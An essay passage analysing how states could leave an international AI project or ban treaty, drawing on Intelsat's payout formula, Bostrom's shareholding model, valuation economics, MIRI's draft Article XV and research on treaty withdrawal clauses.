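The permanent agreements, signed in 1971, introduced a payout. The right to leave is in the main treaty, which appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The sums are in INTELSAT's Operating Agreement, which each government, or a telephone company or authority it had chosen, signed alongside the treaty. A departure went as follows:

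1. The member gave written notice. It lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived, and its membership ended three months later.
2. Within another three months, Intelsat's Board of Governors told the leaver what it would receive.
3. To reach that figure, the Board took the original cost of everything Intelsat owned and subtracted depreciation and debts. It then corrected for any past over- or underpayment of the members' return on their capital, and multiplied the result by the leaver's investment share.
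4. The leaver still had to put in its share of the capital for contracts that Intelsat had authorised before the notice, unless the Board excused it. Intelsat would repay this money as well.
5. Intelsat paid in instalments, over about the same period in which the other members got their own capital back, with interest at a rate the Board set.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Intelsat had spent $800 million on its property, written off $300 million of that and owed $100 million. The valuation would be $400 million, and a member with a 2% share would be due $8 million. If Intelsat had also fallen $20 million behind on the members' returns, the valuation would rise to $420 million and the payout to $8.4 million. If existing contracts still needed $150 million of capital, the leaver would pay in $3 million and get it back later.

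Intelsat paid the leaver out of its revenue, but only after covering running costs, reserves and repayment of the other members' capital, in that order. Only the members' return on their capital ranked lower. This protected the network from a sudden demand for cash, but the leaver still carried some of the risk of a business in which it no longer had a vote.

Two features made the formula easier to accept. Intelsat normally recalculated members' investment shares every March, based on their use of the satellites. Members whose share had grown paid those whose share had shrunk, at the same valuation that applied to leavers. A member that pushed for a low valuation when another left might therefore receive less the next spring if its own share shrank. The agreement also sent disputes with former members to arbitration, so the Board lacked the final say that the committee had in 1964.

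Intelsat had to act faster for states that had belonged to the 1964 body but did not join its successor. It had to value their stakes within three months and pay them within ninety days after they accepted the figure. If a state was still disputing the amount after a year, Intelsat had to set aside the sum it had offered. An AI treaty could apply that rule to every state that leaves, because a project would find it harder to withhold money it had already set aside.

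At least one government, the Republic of China (Taiwan), used the ordinary exit, giving notice on 10 September 1976 and leaving on 10 December. The People's Republic joined in August 1977. Taiwan's departure probably had more to do with the two governments' contest for recognition than with satellites, so it is weak evidence of how well the payout terms worked.

Money was probably enough for a departing Intelsat member because it could keep buying the service. The treaty set the same charges for all applicants for a given type of use, and countries outside the organisation could apply for capacity. Members could also set up separate satellite systems after consulting the others. A leaver gave up its vote and its returns, but its citizens could still telephone abroad. A state leaving a joint AI project would need a similar promise of access before a payment would put it in the same position.

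### Selling shares in an AI company

A state could also leave with money without a payout from a common fund. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Nick Bostrom, 2025) describes an arrangement in which one or more ordinary companies build AGI and investors all over the world can buy shares in them. Its fullest example is a single company, AGI Corp, based in the United States and listed on a stock exchange. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.

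Bostrom does not set out exit terms, but tradable shares make them largely unnecessary. A government that wants to leave sells its shares to a buyer, so the company loses no cash or chips. The market sets the price, so no board has to value the stake. He argues that property law is old and well tested, and may prove more reliable than a new treaty written for the purpose. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they will also have personal reasons to resist a seizure. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The promise against forced sales gives shareholders a right to stay, which a small investor may value as much as a right to leave.

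The model requires less of its members than a joint AI project does. A government could buy shares and keep its own laboratories open, and Bostrom thinks states able to compete with the United States might well do so. Hold-up would then be a smaller problem. A state that closed its programme and held shares instead would depend much more on their sale price.

A state that leaves might get a disappointing price for its shares. In Bostrom's example, shares in AGI Corp come in classes that earn the same profit but carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. The classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A government that bought those shares for influence would have fewer potential buyers for them. A 20% holding in what could be the world's most valuable company would also be hard to sell quickly without driving the price down.

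Secrecy makes shares in an AGI company harder to value. Bostrom notes that the disclosures required of listed companies could reveal sensitive information to competitors, so an AGI company would have reason to publish as little as it could. The market price would then reflect outsiders' guesses. If a government wanted to leave because of something alarming it had learned as an insider, securities law might forbid it to sell its shares until that information was public.

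Bostrom lists keeping some of the company's assets, such as model weights, abroad as a possible protection for foreign investors. This would make confiscation harder, but would also bring back some of the risk that paying in money is supposed to avoid. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom explains that he developed his broader proposal so that people could compare it with other options, not out of strong conviction.

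### What the share is worth

A treaty could copy Intelsat's formula, but the formula suited Intelsat for a reason that would not apply to a joint AI project. Intelsat's Board had to set the members' return close to the cost of money in world markets, with an allowance for risk. When an investment earns only the going rate, its book value is roughly what it is worth. Suppose Intelsat holds 100 of a member's capital, repays 50 a year for two years and adds 10% a year on the outstanding balance. The member receives 60 in the first year and 55 in the second. At an interest rate of 10%, those payments are worth 60/1.1 + 55/1.21 today, which comes to 100, the same as the book value.

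A project close to AGI might earn far more than the going rate of return, or nothing. Suppose a project has spent $200 billion, including $4 billion from a member with a 2% share. It spent $150 billion on chips and buildings, which the accounts now value at $60 billion because chips lose value fast, and the rest on salaries and electricity. The members think success would bring profits worth $20 trillion in today's money, and failure none. If the member with the 2% share left, it would have to spend $80 billion to rebuild a serious programme of its own.

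| Basis of payment | Calculation | Payment to the 2% member |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | 2% of $60 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Contributions returned | What it paid in | $4 billion |
| Expected profit, at a 10% chance of success | 2% of $2 trillion | $40 billion |
| Cost of rebuilding a programme | The same whatever its share | $80 billion |
| Expected profit, at a 50% chance of success | 2% of $10 trillion | $200 billion |

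The highest figure in the table is more than 160 times the lowest, and a reasonable negotiator could defend the principle behind each row. Returning contributions is the easiest method to audit, but it pays the leaver nothing for the risk it took or the ideas its engineers brought. Book value is a worse measure for an AI project than it was for Intelsat, because the accounts would probably record the project's most valuable asset, the weights, at their training cost or omit them entirely.

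Paying a leaver the cost of rebuilding comes closest to undoing hold-up, since it would put the leaver roughly back where it started. But a laboratory costs about the same for a member with a 2% share as for one with 15%. If eight small members each had a right to $80 billion, the project would have promised them $640 billion, over three times what it had ever spent, and the largest funder is unlikely to sign such an agreement.

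Expected profit is the best measure of what the leaver gives up, but the hardest to agree on. There is no record of past AGI projects from which to estimate the odds of success. The leaver will argue for 50% and the remaining members for 10%, and an arbitrator would have little evidence except the views of the project's own engineers, who work for one of the parties. At 50%, the payment would equal the project's entire past spending and would be due before the profits meant to justify it have come in.

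Britain's departure from the European Union shows how much the method of calculating a leaver's payment can matter, even for a bank with audited accounts. Britain owned about 16% of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. Under Article 150 of the 2019 Withdrawal Agreement, the bank returns Britain's €3.5 billion of paid-in capital in twelve annual instalments ending in 2030, but Britain gets no share of the bank's accumulated profits. The House of Lords European Union Committee, in *Brexit: the European Investment Bank* (2019), put that share at about €7.6 billion. Paying Britain its share of the bank's book value would therefore have given it roughly three times as much as returning its contributions.

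A good way to avoid estimating the project's odds of success is to give the leaver a share of future profits. The leaver could give up its votes and its access but keep a right to 2% of the project's profits for a fixed number of years. If the project succeeds, the leaver gets its share of the actual profits. If it fails, the leaver has lost no more than the members who stayed. The leaver would also have some reason to want the project to do well.

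The remaining members can erode a profit claim because they decide what counts as profit. They could spend the revenue on more chips every year, or supply themselves with AI services at cost, and report no profit. A treaty could guard against this by guaranteeing a minimum, such as the return of the leaver's contributions with interest, and by basing the rest on revenue, which is harder to hide. The payments would still leave out any military strength or political influence the members gain from AGI, since these gains don't appear in the accounts, though they may matter more to a government than dividends do.

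Settling the formula at the founding would also help, because most members would not yet know whether they would leave or stay. The United States, however, would hold half the equity and host half the compute, so it could expect to be paying leavers and would push for a low price from the start.

### Letting the owners name the price

Companies in joint ventures have the same trouble agreeing on a price, and they can avoid the need for a valuer with what lawyers call a shotgun clause or a Texas shoot-out. One owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. This works like two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses.

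Suppose A and B each own half of a venture, which A values at 100 and B at 60. If A doesn't know B's valuation, its safest choice is to name a price of 50, half its own valuation, because it will then be equally content to buy or sell. B sells, receiving 50 for a half it values at 30, and the venture goes to the owner who values it more. If A does know B's valuation, it can name 30, the lowest price at which B will sell, and so pay 30 for a half it values at 50.

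This protection depends on B being able to buy. Suppose B can raise only 10 and A names a price of 11. B values a half at 30 and would pay 11 for it if it could, but the clause forces it to sell. It leaves with 11, which is 19 less than the half was worth to it.

A small state facing the United States would be in B's position, and raising the cash might be the lesser problem. To buy out the host, it would have to take over data centres on American soil and run them against the wishes of the US government, which had just lost them. No one would believe that it could, so the host could safely name a very low price.

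Drafters can fix some of this. The treaty could give B a year to find the money, or let B transfer its right to buy to another state, as Intelsat's 1964 treaty let a leaver transfer its stake. It could also let the weaker side name the price. If B knows that A values the whole at 100, it can name a price of 49 for a half share and A will buy, because a half is worth 50 to A. But if B guesses too high and names 55, A will sell, and B will owe money it does not have.

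B would be guessing about a project whose progress the host can see more clearly. Richard Brooks, Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier studied this situation in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (2010). In their model, one owner knows more than the other about what the business is worth, and the owners avoid the shoot-out and instead make ordinary offers to buy or sell, which often fail. Their laboratory experiments supported this. This reluctance would help explain why owners often put such clauses in contracts but rarely use them.

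Whether any rule could do better depends partly on how the owners' shares are divided. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987), by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer, shows that when the shares are fairly equal, rules can always give the whole business to the owner who values it most and compensate the others, without using outside money or leaving anyone expecting to do worse than by keeping their share. No rules can do this when the shares are very unequal.

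The reason is that an owner's incentive to misstate its valuation depends on its share. An owner with half the business may end up as the buyer or the seller. Exaggerating the value would help it as a seller but hurt it as a buyer, so it has little to gain by doing so. An owner with 95% has much more to sell than to buy, so it will overstate the value, while the owner of the other 5% will understate it because it has much more to buy. These misstatements can prevent a deal that would have suited both.

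There is a limit to how unequal the shares can be. If each owner's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, the squares of two owners' shares must add up to no more than 2/3, so neither can own more than about 79%. Under the same assumption, the shares of *n* owners, each raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), must add up to no more than *n*/(*n* + 1).

A 52% holder passes this test comfortably. If the United States held 52% and eight other members held 6% each, the total would be 0.82, against a limit of 0.90. If we count only the equity of the nine founders in MacAskill's draft, and divide the other eight founders' part equally, the United States would hold 78% and the total would be 0.895, just under the limit. Shares this unequal therefore do not by themselves rule out an efficient break-up.

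The test assumes, however, that any owner might value the business most and could afford to buy it. In a joint AI project, everyone knows the host will be the buyer. The host will therefore understate the value and the small members will overstate it, as they would if the shares were far more unequal than they are.

One member's departure does not break up the whole project either. Only the leaver's 2% is for sale, and the leaver owns it outright. This situation is closer to one that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), in which one seller faces one buyer, each knows only its own valuation, and either valuation might be higher. They proved that no voluntary rules can then secure every worthwhile sale unless an outsider puts in money.

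That favours setting the price by a formula in the treaty rather than by negotiation. The formula will sometimes produce the wrong price, but the price will be available when it is needed, and neither side can gain by bluffing about how much it values the share.

### What money could not buy back

Even a fair payment may be of limited use to a state that wanted AI. It would have to wait behind other customers for chips, perhaps under export controls written by the partners it had just left. Its engineers may have settled abroad. By the time it had a new programme running, the joint project would have advanced by several years.

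If a leaver can quickly turn money into chips and a good model, paying it in cash spreads AI capability almost as surely as handing over chips would. The argument that cash does not spread AI therefore holds only when the leaver cannot do this, and then cash is poor compensation for a state that gave up its own programme. Cash works best for a member that joined mainly for the profits, or one that can buy what it needs from somebody else.

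Two departures from strategic projects show what can happen. The first was from Eurodif, a company that France and several European partners founded in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. Two years later Iran, under the Shah, acquired an indirect 10% stake when its atomic energy organisation took 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant, and expected a tenth of the enriched uranium.

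After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its order, stopped paying and asked for the loan back. Eurodif claimed damages for the broken contract and persuaded a French court to freeze the loan repayments as security. France's highest civil court ruled in 1984 that a foreign state's immunity does not always protect money tied to the commercial dealings in dispute. France made part payments in 1986 and 1987, and the two governments settled in December 1991, twelve years after the revolution.

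Published accounts usually put Iran's total at about $1.6 billion. American consumer prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so that sum bought less than the original billion had, although the settlement also dealt with French companies' claims against Iran. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but had no right to any enriched uranium. Oliver Meier, in *Arms Control Today* in 2006, treated the episode as a warning about relying on enrichment abroad. Iranian officials have often cited it as a reason to enrich at home.

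Withholding the technology and paying Iran money, late and after a court fight, did not keep a determined state from seeking the technology elsewhere. The payout alone does not explain Iran's own enrichment programme, because Iran had other motives and was in touch with A. Q. Khan's smuggling network by 1987, before the final settlement. Iran had also broken its contract, which is one reason the payment took so long, so the case leaves open whether a payer would honour its terms towards a blameless leaver.

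Britain's loss of secure access to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, was more orderly. Anyone can use Galileo's open signal, but governments and armed forces have an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service. A 2011 EU decision, made while Britain was a member, lets outside countries use it only under special agreements with the EU. During the Brexit talks, the EU refused to let British companies keep working on the system's security, and the British government concluded it could not rely on a signal whose workings it was not allowed to inspect. In November 2018 it announced it would not use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure.

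Britain had put roughly £1.2 billion into Galileo and got none of it back. The government set aside £92 million to design a British replacement, which was estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion in full. In September 2020 it cancelled that programme to look at cheaper alternatives. A full refund would have covered between a quarter and two-fifths of the replacement's cost, and companies in Britain already had experience building Galileo's satellites and control systems.

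Britain could give up because it still had the American GPS system, including the military signal. A state that left a joint AI project with only money would need a similar supplier. The project itself could be that supplier if its treaty gave former members the right to buy access at the members' price, as Intelsat did with satellite capacity. The leaver would then have an income and a service, and the project would keep the weights. However, the leaver would again depend on the partners it had left.

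## The case for leaving without AI capability

A state that leaves with cash can spend it on chips. Anyone who thinks a badly made superintelligence could kill everybody will see that as a reason to reject any exit that lets a state take its share. On this view, a state that leaves should take nothing and also give up the AI hardware it already has.

The most detailed exit terms of this kind come from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Its November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes the full text of a treaty-like agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from developing more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while members keep using existing models. Because the agreement is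 a ban, it has no shared model or equity to divide. Its withdrawal clause, Article XV, goes much further than most.

### Why the danger would outweigh the leaver's claims

The drafters define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They doubt that anyone could make it safe with present methods. Engineers do not write a model's goals line by line, and nobody can read its weights well enough to predict how it would behave in a new situation. Experts disagree about the danger, but the drafters report that many put the chance of human extinction at around 10%. The drafters argue that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station.

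If a country that builds superintelligence carelessly would endanger countries that had no part in the decision, then one reckless project would be enough to make every other country's restraint useless. A departing state's claim to something in return for the laboratories it gave up may be fair, but it would matter little compared with that danger.

A former member may also be more dangerous than a state that never joined. MIRI expects the coalition to include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware, so a state that leaves is likely to have a lot of it. If that state starts racing towards superintelligence, others may conclude that they have to race too.

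Even a modest share could become dangerous later. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. After five years at that rate, training an equally capable model would take 1/243 of the original computation. The agreement restricts the research behind such improvements, but a state that had left could resume it.

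This argument depends on the premise that one more builder would add a great deal of risk. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny, or who expects reliable safety methods soon, has much less reason to make a departing state give up its AI capability. MIRI's drafters accept that the restrictions should end once such methods have a record of success over several years.

### What Article XV requires

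The agreement has no end date. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have jeopardized its supreme interests. This condition is easy to meet because the member decides alone and does not have to give its reasons. The member must give twelve months' notice, and the main difficulty arises during that period.

A state that leaves must help the coalition's technical staff and the members of its Executive Council (initially the United States and China) certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. Under their supervision, it must move all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of the country to recipients the Council approves, or permanently disable them.

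"Large" here means more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. The drafters set the threshold this low because, on their assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the agreement bans training runs. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours. A state that kept one good-sized data centre could therefore pass the limit within days of leaving.

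Read literally, Article XV requires a state that leaves to be unable to run models above the training limit, as well as unable to build them. Between 50 and 100 such models already existed by mid-2025, and members could keep using them. A former member might still rent time on the members' monitored chips, since the agreement does not ban remote use by outsiders, but the drafters mention such a ban as a possible further step.

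Article XV does not provide for paying a state that leaves. The accompanying notes discuss compensating American owners if the US government takes their chips when the agreement begins, but they do not extend the idea to a state that gives up its chips when it leaves. Nothing in the argument rules out such a payment, though it would have to be in a form that the state could not turn back into AI hardware.

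The clause has some gaps. Chips in clusters below the limit can stay in the country, and the rule against wiring them together no longer binds the state once it has left. The certifiers would have to find a way to allow for that. The agreement also has no rule for a year that ends without a certificate. Withdrawal would apparently still take effect, and the other members would have to decide what to do about a former partner with working data centres.

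A bigger problem arises if the leaver is the United States or China. The Executive Council acts by consensus, and the agreement does not suspend the vote of a member that has given notice. After giving notice, the United States could block the Council from approving a destination for American chips, or from ruling that it had broken the agreement. Intelsat had a better rule, since its members lost their votes as soon as they gave notice. In an earlier *Article XV*, which MIRI drafted for a more centralised treaty, the leaver owed the same duties to an international agency. The later draft gives the two strongest states more control, which probably makes them more likely to sign, but it also makes the exit terms harder to enforce against them.

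### Sanctions, sabotage and force

A state that withdraws remains exposed to Article XII, under which any member may act if it has credible evidence that a government or company, inside or outside the coalition, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try.

Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or use military force to destroy them. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, must not use the operation to change a regime or take territory, and must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate on the target's behalf. The Executive Council reviews the attack, but a member does not need its permission first.

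The agreement's definitions count unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. The coalition could therefore consider a former member a legitimate target even if it wanted only a commercial chatbot of that size.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents an orderly exit as a means of avoiding war. Governments that come to fear superintelligence may attack a rival's data centres whether or not a treaty mentions such attacks, but they have less reason to attack a state that has let inspectors certify its disarmament as it leaves. The argument has some merit, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without any treaty article that authorised it. A state that leaves the coalition openly and keeps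 its chips might be in more danger than one that hands them over, even if it looks safer on paper.

The legal basis is doubtful, though. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. A training run is at most a developing threat, and many international lawyers reject the use of force against such threats. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so the coalition could not widen the self-defence exception by agreement. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so it would not bind the state under attack, which would have left.

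The threat is also much more believable against some departing states than others. A coalition led by Washington and Beijing could probably frighten a middle power into giving up its computing clusters. But if the United States withdrew, it is hard to imagine China bombing data centres in Texas, or an American president believing that it would.

### Locks that work before anyone leaves

The drafters acknowledge that the duties in Article XV go beyond what they could readily find in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties. They justify these duties by the risk that one departure would set off others. They also doubt that duties and penalties will always be enough, since North Korea kept its nuclear programme after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite sanctions.

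Some precautions apply long before a member gives notice that it will leave. Members can sell one another AI chips fairly freely, but selling chipmaking equipment requires the Executive Council's consensus, and the Council must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. Equipment is treated more strictly because chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. A particular concern is that a country could join, build up a chip industry with its partners' help, and then leave. The Council may also cap the number of AI chips that members make each year, so that no member has a large surplus to leave with.

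Their notes name three stronger locks, none of which is in the agreement itself:

- **Mutual kill switches.** The United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's large clusters.
- **Shared licences.** New chips would need regular approval from several states to keep working, and those states could stop approving the chips of one that left.
- **Third-country sites.** Members would put important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy them.

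MacAskill's proposal also uses kill switches, along with weights that no single founder can unlock, but mainly to stop the host from taking over the project. The drafters do not discuss the risk that a kill switch meant as a lock against withdrawal would work just as well against a member still inside the agreement. A government that could turn off its partner's data centres could threaten to do so over a trade dispute or a vote it was about to lose, which would be a crude form of hold-up. Requiring several states to agree before using the switch would reduce this danger, but it would also slow the response, and a leaver with one loyal ally might be able to block it. Placing the data centres in a third country would give that country leverage over all the members.

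### The 2023 treaty that let leavers keep their chips

Article XV is unusual compared with an earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company in London, and shared MIRI's fear of human extinction from AI.

His withdrawal clause uses almost the same "extraordinary events" formula. A departing state must send the UN Secretary-General a statement of the events that threaten its supreme interests, which MIRI's version does not require, and its withdrawal takes effect six months later. The state does not have to surrender or disable anything. There is no certificate, no continuing duty after exit and no article authorising force, although members must report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council.

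A state could therefore spend the six months preparing a training run and start it on the day it became free to do so. The other members might at least anticipate this, because they would have had reports of where its large concentrations of chips were. Anyone who accepts Miotti's view of the danger should find this clause too weak, and it looks more like a standard provision carried over from arms control than a considered answer to the problem. But it would be far easier for a government to sign.

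### From a ban to a project that builds

Nobody has written terms like Article XV for a joint AI project, but some of the reasoning transfers well. The remaining members would also have to worry that a departing state will quickly build something dangerous, so they would have the same reasons to want a long notice period and inspectors in its data centres. The worry might even be greater. Under an effective ban, a leaver has to start from models not much more capable than today's, whereas a member of a joint project may have seen how a far more advanced model was made and may already be running a copy.

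Enforcement would be harder for the same reason. Inspectors can count chips and watch someone destroy them, but they cannot be sure that a government has deleted every copy of a model's weights. MIRI accepts that it is not feasible to stop people from using weights that developers have already released. It prefers to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards the coalition would also have to control how people run it. For members to leave without AI capability, a project would therefore need to deny them the weights from the start.

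The same terms would be much less fair in a joint project. A state that leaves MIRI's coalition loses its chips, but the remaining members are still forbidden to build superintelligence. It has less AI than they do, but it doesn't have to live beside a superintelligence they control. A state that left a joint project would lose its chips while its former partners went on building superintelligence. If it left because it considered the project's alignment target dangerous, it would have no say in the result and no way to protect itself from it.

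A similar imbalance helped defeat an early plan to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection while its rival was still armed. It refused, partly for this reason and partly for others, including Baruch's demand that no country should be able to veto punishments. A joint AI project with strict exit terms would repeat the imbalance for every member that left.

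The project's members would also have a weaker argument for imposing the terms than MIRI's coalition, which can tell a leaver that nobody should build superintelligence yet. The members would have to argue that only their project should build it. That may be true, if one careful project with many overseers is safer than several hurried ones. But the members would profit from the monopoly, and a leaver could reasonably suspect that this had influenced their judgement.

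A rule that looks equal can favour the host, as the example of states A and B shows. Suppose the treaty strips any state that leaves of all its AI capability. A never has to leave, because it can make B's membership less and less worthwhile until B goes, and then carry on with the machines on its own soil. A's outside option is still 70 and B's is still 0, so if they split the surplus equally, B is back at 15 of the 100 units. If neither state had an outside option, they would split the 100 units equally, and B would do better than it did before joining. The rule would protect B in this way only if the whole project had to stop when any member left, and then the smallest member could close it down by resigning.

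Under both drafts, the ban could eventually give way to development. MIRI's draft lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions, and Miotti's treaty calls for talks on an international agency that would study powerful AI and could end the moratorium. Neither draft has separate exit terms for that stage. If the coalition kept Article XV unchanged, the clause would protect the states building superintelligence, although it was meant to keep all states from having it.

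### Whether a great power would sign

The obvious objection is political. In an online discussion of MIRI's agreement, a reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked what superpower would hand over power that it could never take back. The reader argued that if China proposed the agreement, Washington could dismiss it as a trick to slow America down. Even a president who took the danger seriously would have to persuade the politicians and business leaders who had put him in office.

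One of the drafters replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area and that governments would negotiate the clause heavily. He added, "I don't have much confidence in the particular withdrawal terms." But he defended the general idea, because the agreement assumes that at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence and are working to keep AI hardware away from outsiders. In that situation, a country that joined could run existing models on its chips, while one that stayed out would have no chips or risk an attack on its AI programme. Refusing to sign, or withdrawing, would not look very attractive.

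The objection overstates how permanent the commitment is. The United States and China can amend the agreement by consensus and can veto the technical staff's decisions, so together they could relax Article XV or abolish it. Under the rules, neither could leave on its own and take its chips. That is still a great deal to ask of a superpower, but less than permanently surrendering power to a world authority.

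The drafter's reply works only if the coalition can keep chips from outsiders. MIRI makes a good case that it could do so against most countries. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the main processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. China is trying to reproduce each of these steps but making slow progress. If the United States, China and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, a country outside it would have almost no chance of making state-of-the-art chips, and its existing chips would gradually fail.

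Denying chips to a state that leaves works best on the states that are least able to build superintelligence anyway. If the United States withdrew, it would take with it most of the chip designers, one of the three memory companies, and an enormous stock of working chips. The rest of the coalition could cut off new processors from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, if those governments were willing to defy Washington. Even then, the existing chips would last for several years, and by MIRI's own account a few years might be enough to build something catastrophic. China has fewer advanced chips, but it has its own chip industry and would have a strong incentive to develop it faster.

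MIRI recognises part of this problem. It describes the membership of countries with very large numbers of chips as vital, and accepts that members with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and race if they doubt that the coalition can stop a rogue project. A participant in the online discussion, who favours a slower, supervised build-up of AI over a halt, reported that such arrangements often collapsed in war games he had helped run. This is weak evidence because he gave no details, but like MIRI he concluded that leaving should be harder.

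The reply is also weak before the coalition exists, when a state can stay out without losing access to anything. MIRI answers that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis or near miss suddenly produces it, and suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and some information sharing, go on to secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits. The incident channel they discussed in September 2026 belongs early in that sequence. Governments risk little by taking such steps because they can drop them at any time. Article XV would come at the end, so the staged plan postpones the hardest decision without making it much easier.

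Smaller states, by contrast, have no large chip industry to fall back on, and a coalition that included both superpowers could plausibly shut them out of the market. Many would probably sign a clause like Article XV because being shut out would be worse. They could join an AI project led by the same powers for the same reason, but that would not ease their fear of hold-up.

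## Whether a right to leave holds an agreement together

MIRI's drafters want leaving to be hard because they fear that one departure would set off others. The example of states A and B gave a reason to make leaving easier, since a weak state that can leave on decent terms has less to fear from joining. Political scientists and lawyers have studied both effects for decades, mostly in treaties on trade, arms and the environment, where a departing state seldom takes anything with it. Evidence about members who leave with a share has to come from less similar cases: communes, companies and a cryptocurrency collective.

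### Exit as insurance

A government that signs a long treaty cannot know how the treaty will affect it in ten years, when the world or its partners may have changed. A withdrawal clause insures it against those changes by limiting its worst loss to what it would lose by leaving, so it can sign more treaties and promise more in each. A long notice period gives it warning before a partner withdraws and protects it from one that would otherwise leave as soon as leaving was to its advantage. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) draw both points from earlier legal and political research in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*.

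The best-known formal version concerns a milder right than leaving, the escape clause, which lets a government break its promise for a while, accept a penalty that the treaty fixed in advance, and then return. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that set trade barriers year after year and cannot foresee how hard their own industries will press them for protection. In the model, agreements with an escape clause last longer and are easier to reach, partly because governments know the clause leaves the division of the gains open to adjustment.

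If the price of escape is too low, governments use it whenever it is convenient, and if it is too high, they break the treaty outright. A joint AI project could copy the idea by letting a member sit out one training run, or stop contributing engineers for a year, in return for a payment. The model does not cover a right to leave permanently with a copy of the weights.

States also differ in how much they want the insurance. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger gives up a chance to renegotiate from that strength when it agrees to make leaving harder. It will therefore ask for easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. In a joint AI project, the host state is the most likely to grow stronger, so it might well insist on an easy exit for itself. The small members need the insurance more, because their own programmes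 decay every year, but they have less power to demand it.

### Exit as a threat

A right to leave is also a means of pressure. The United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) treats both withdrawals as attempts to be heard, which Hirschman called "voice". The loss of American money and support pressed the organisations to change, and the United States later rejoined. Helfer thinks exit can both damage and support cooperation. A departure may discredit an organisation, but a state that announces its withdrawal and follows the procedure shows more respect for the rules than one that stays and cheats.

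In *Valuing Exit Options* (2006), the political scientist Jenna Bednar identifies a less obvious danger. Her model is about federations, though its logic fits any group of governments that produce something together. Each member gains if all keep their promises, but each would rather contribute less than it promised. Members can't see clearly what the others are doing. When results look bad enough, they punish one another by contributing even less, which hurts everyone for a time.

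If members have a tolerable alternative outside the union, a member facing punishment can leave instead of enduring it, so the group can no longer threaten anything worse than leaving. Punishments get milder, members hold back more, and the union produces less. In Bednar's formula, the amount each member holds back is inversely proportional to the severity of the punishment. In one of her numerical examples, three governments each hold back a ninth of what they owe, and halving the punishment would raise that to two-ninths.

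Bednar finds that an exit option can hurt the state that has it. If the option is better than membership in a thriving union, the state gains by taking it. But a middling option, which no state would choose while the union was working well, makes every member worse off because it weakens compliance. Bednar concludes that members of a union worth having should agree to make leaving as unattractive as they can.

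This conflicts with the A-and-B example less than it seems to, because the two involve different dangers. In the example, A might use its strength to take more than its share, and B's right to leave restrained it. Bednar's members are equally strong, and the danger is that they shirk, for instance by keeping their best engineers at home or running a secret laboratory. The same exit clause that protects a small state from bullying by a stronger one also protects a member that cheats from its partners. If members worry about both dangers, they could deny the payout to any member that an arbitrator finds in serious breach, provided the host does not control the arbitrator.

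### What the treaty data show

Most treaties let their members leave. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 70% of a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection have a withdrawal provision and 19% have an escape clause. Because the sample is random, it includes many routine agreements as well as the famous ones.

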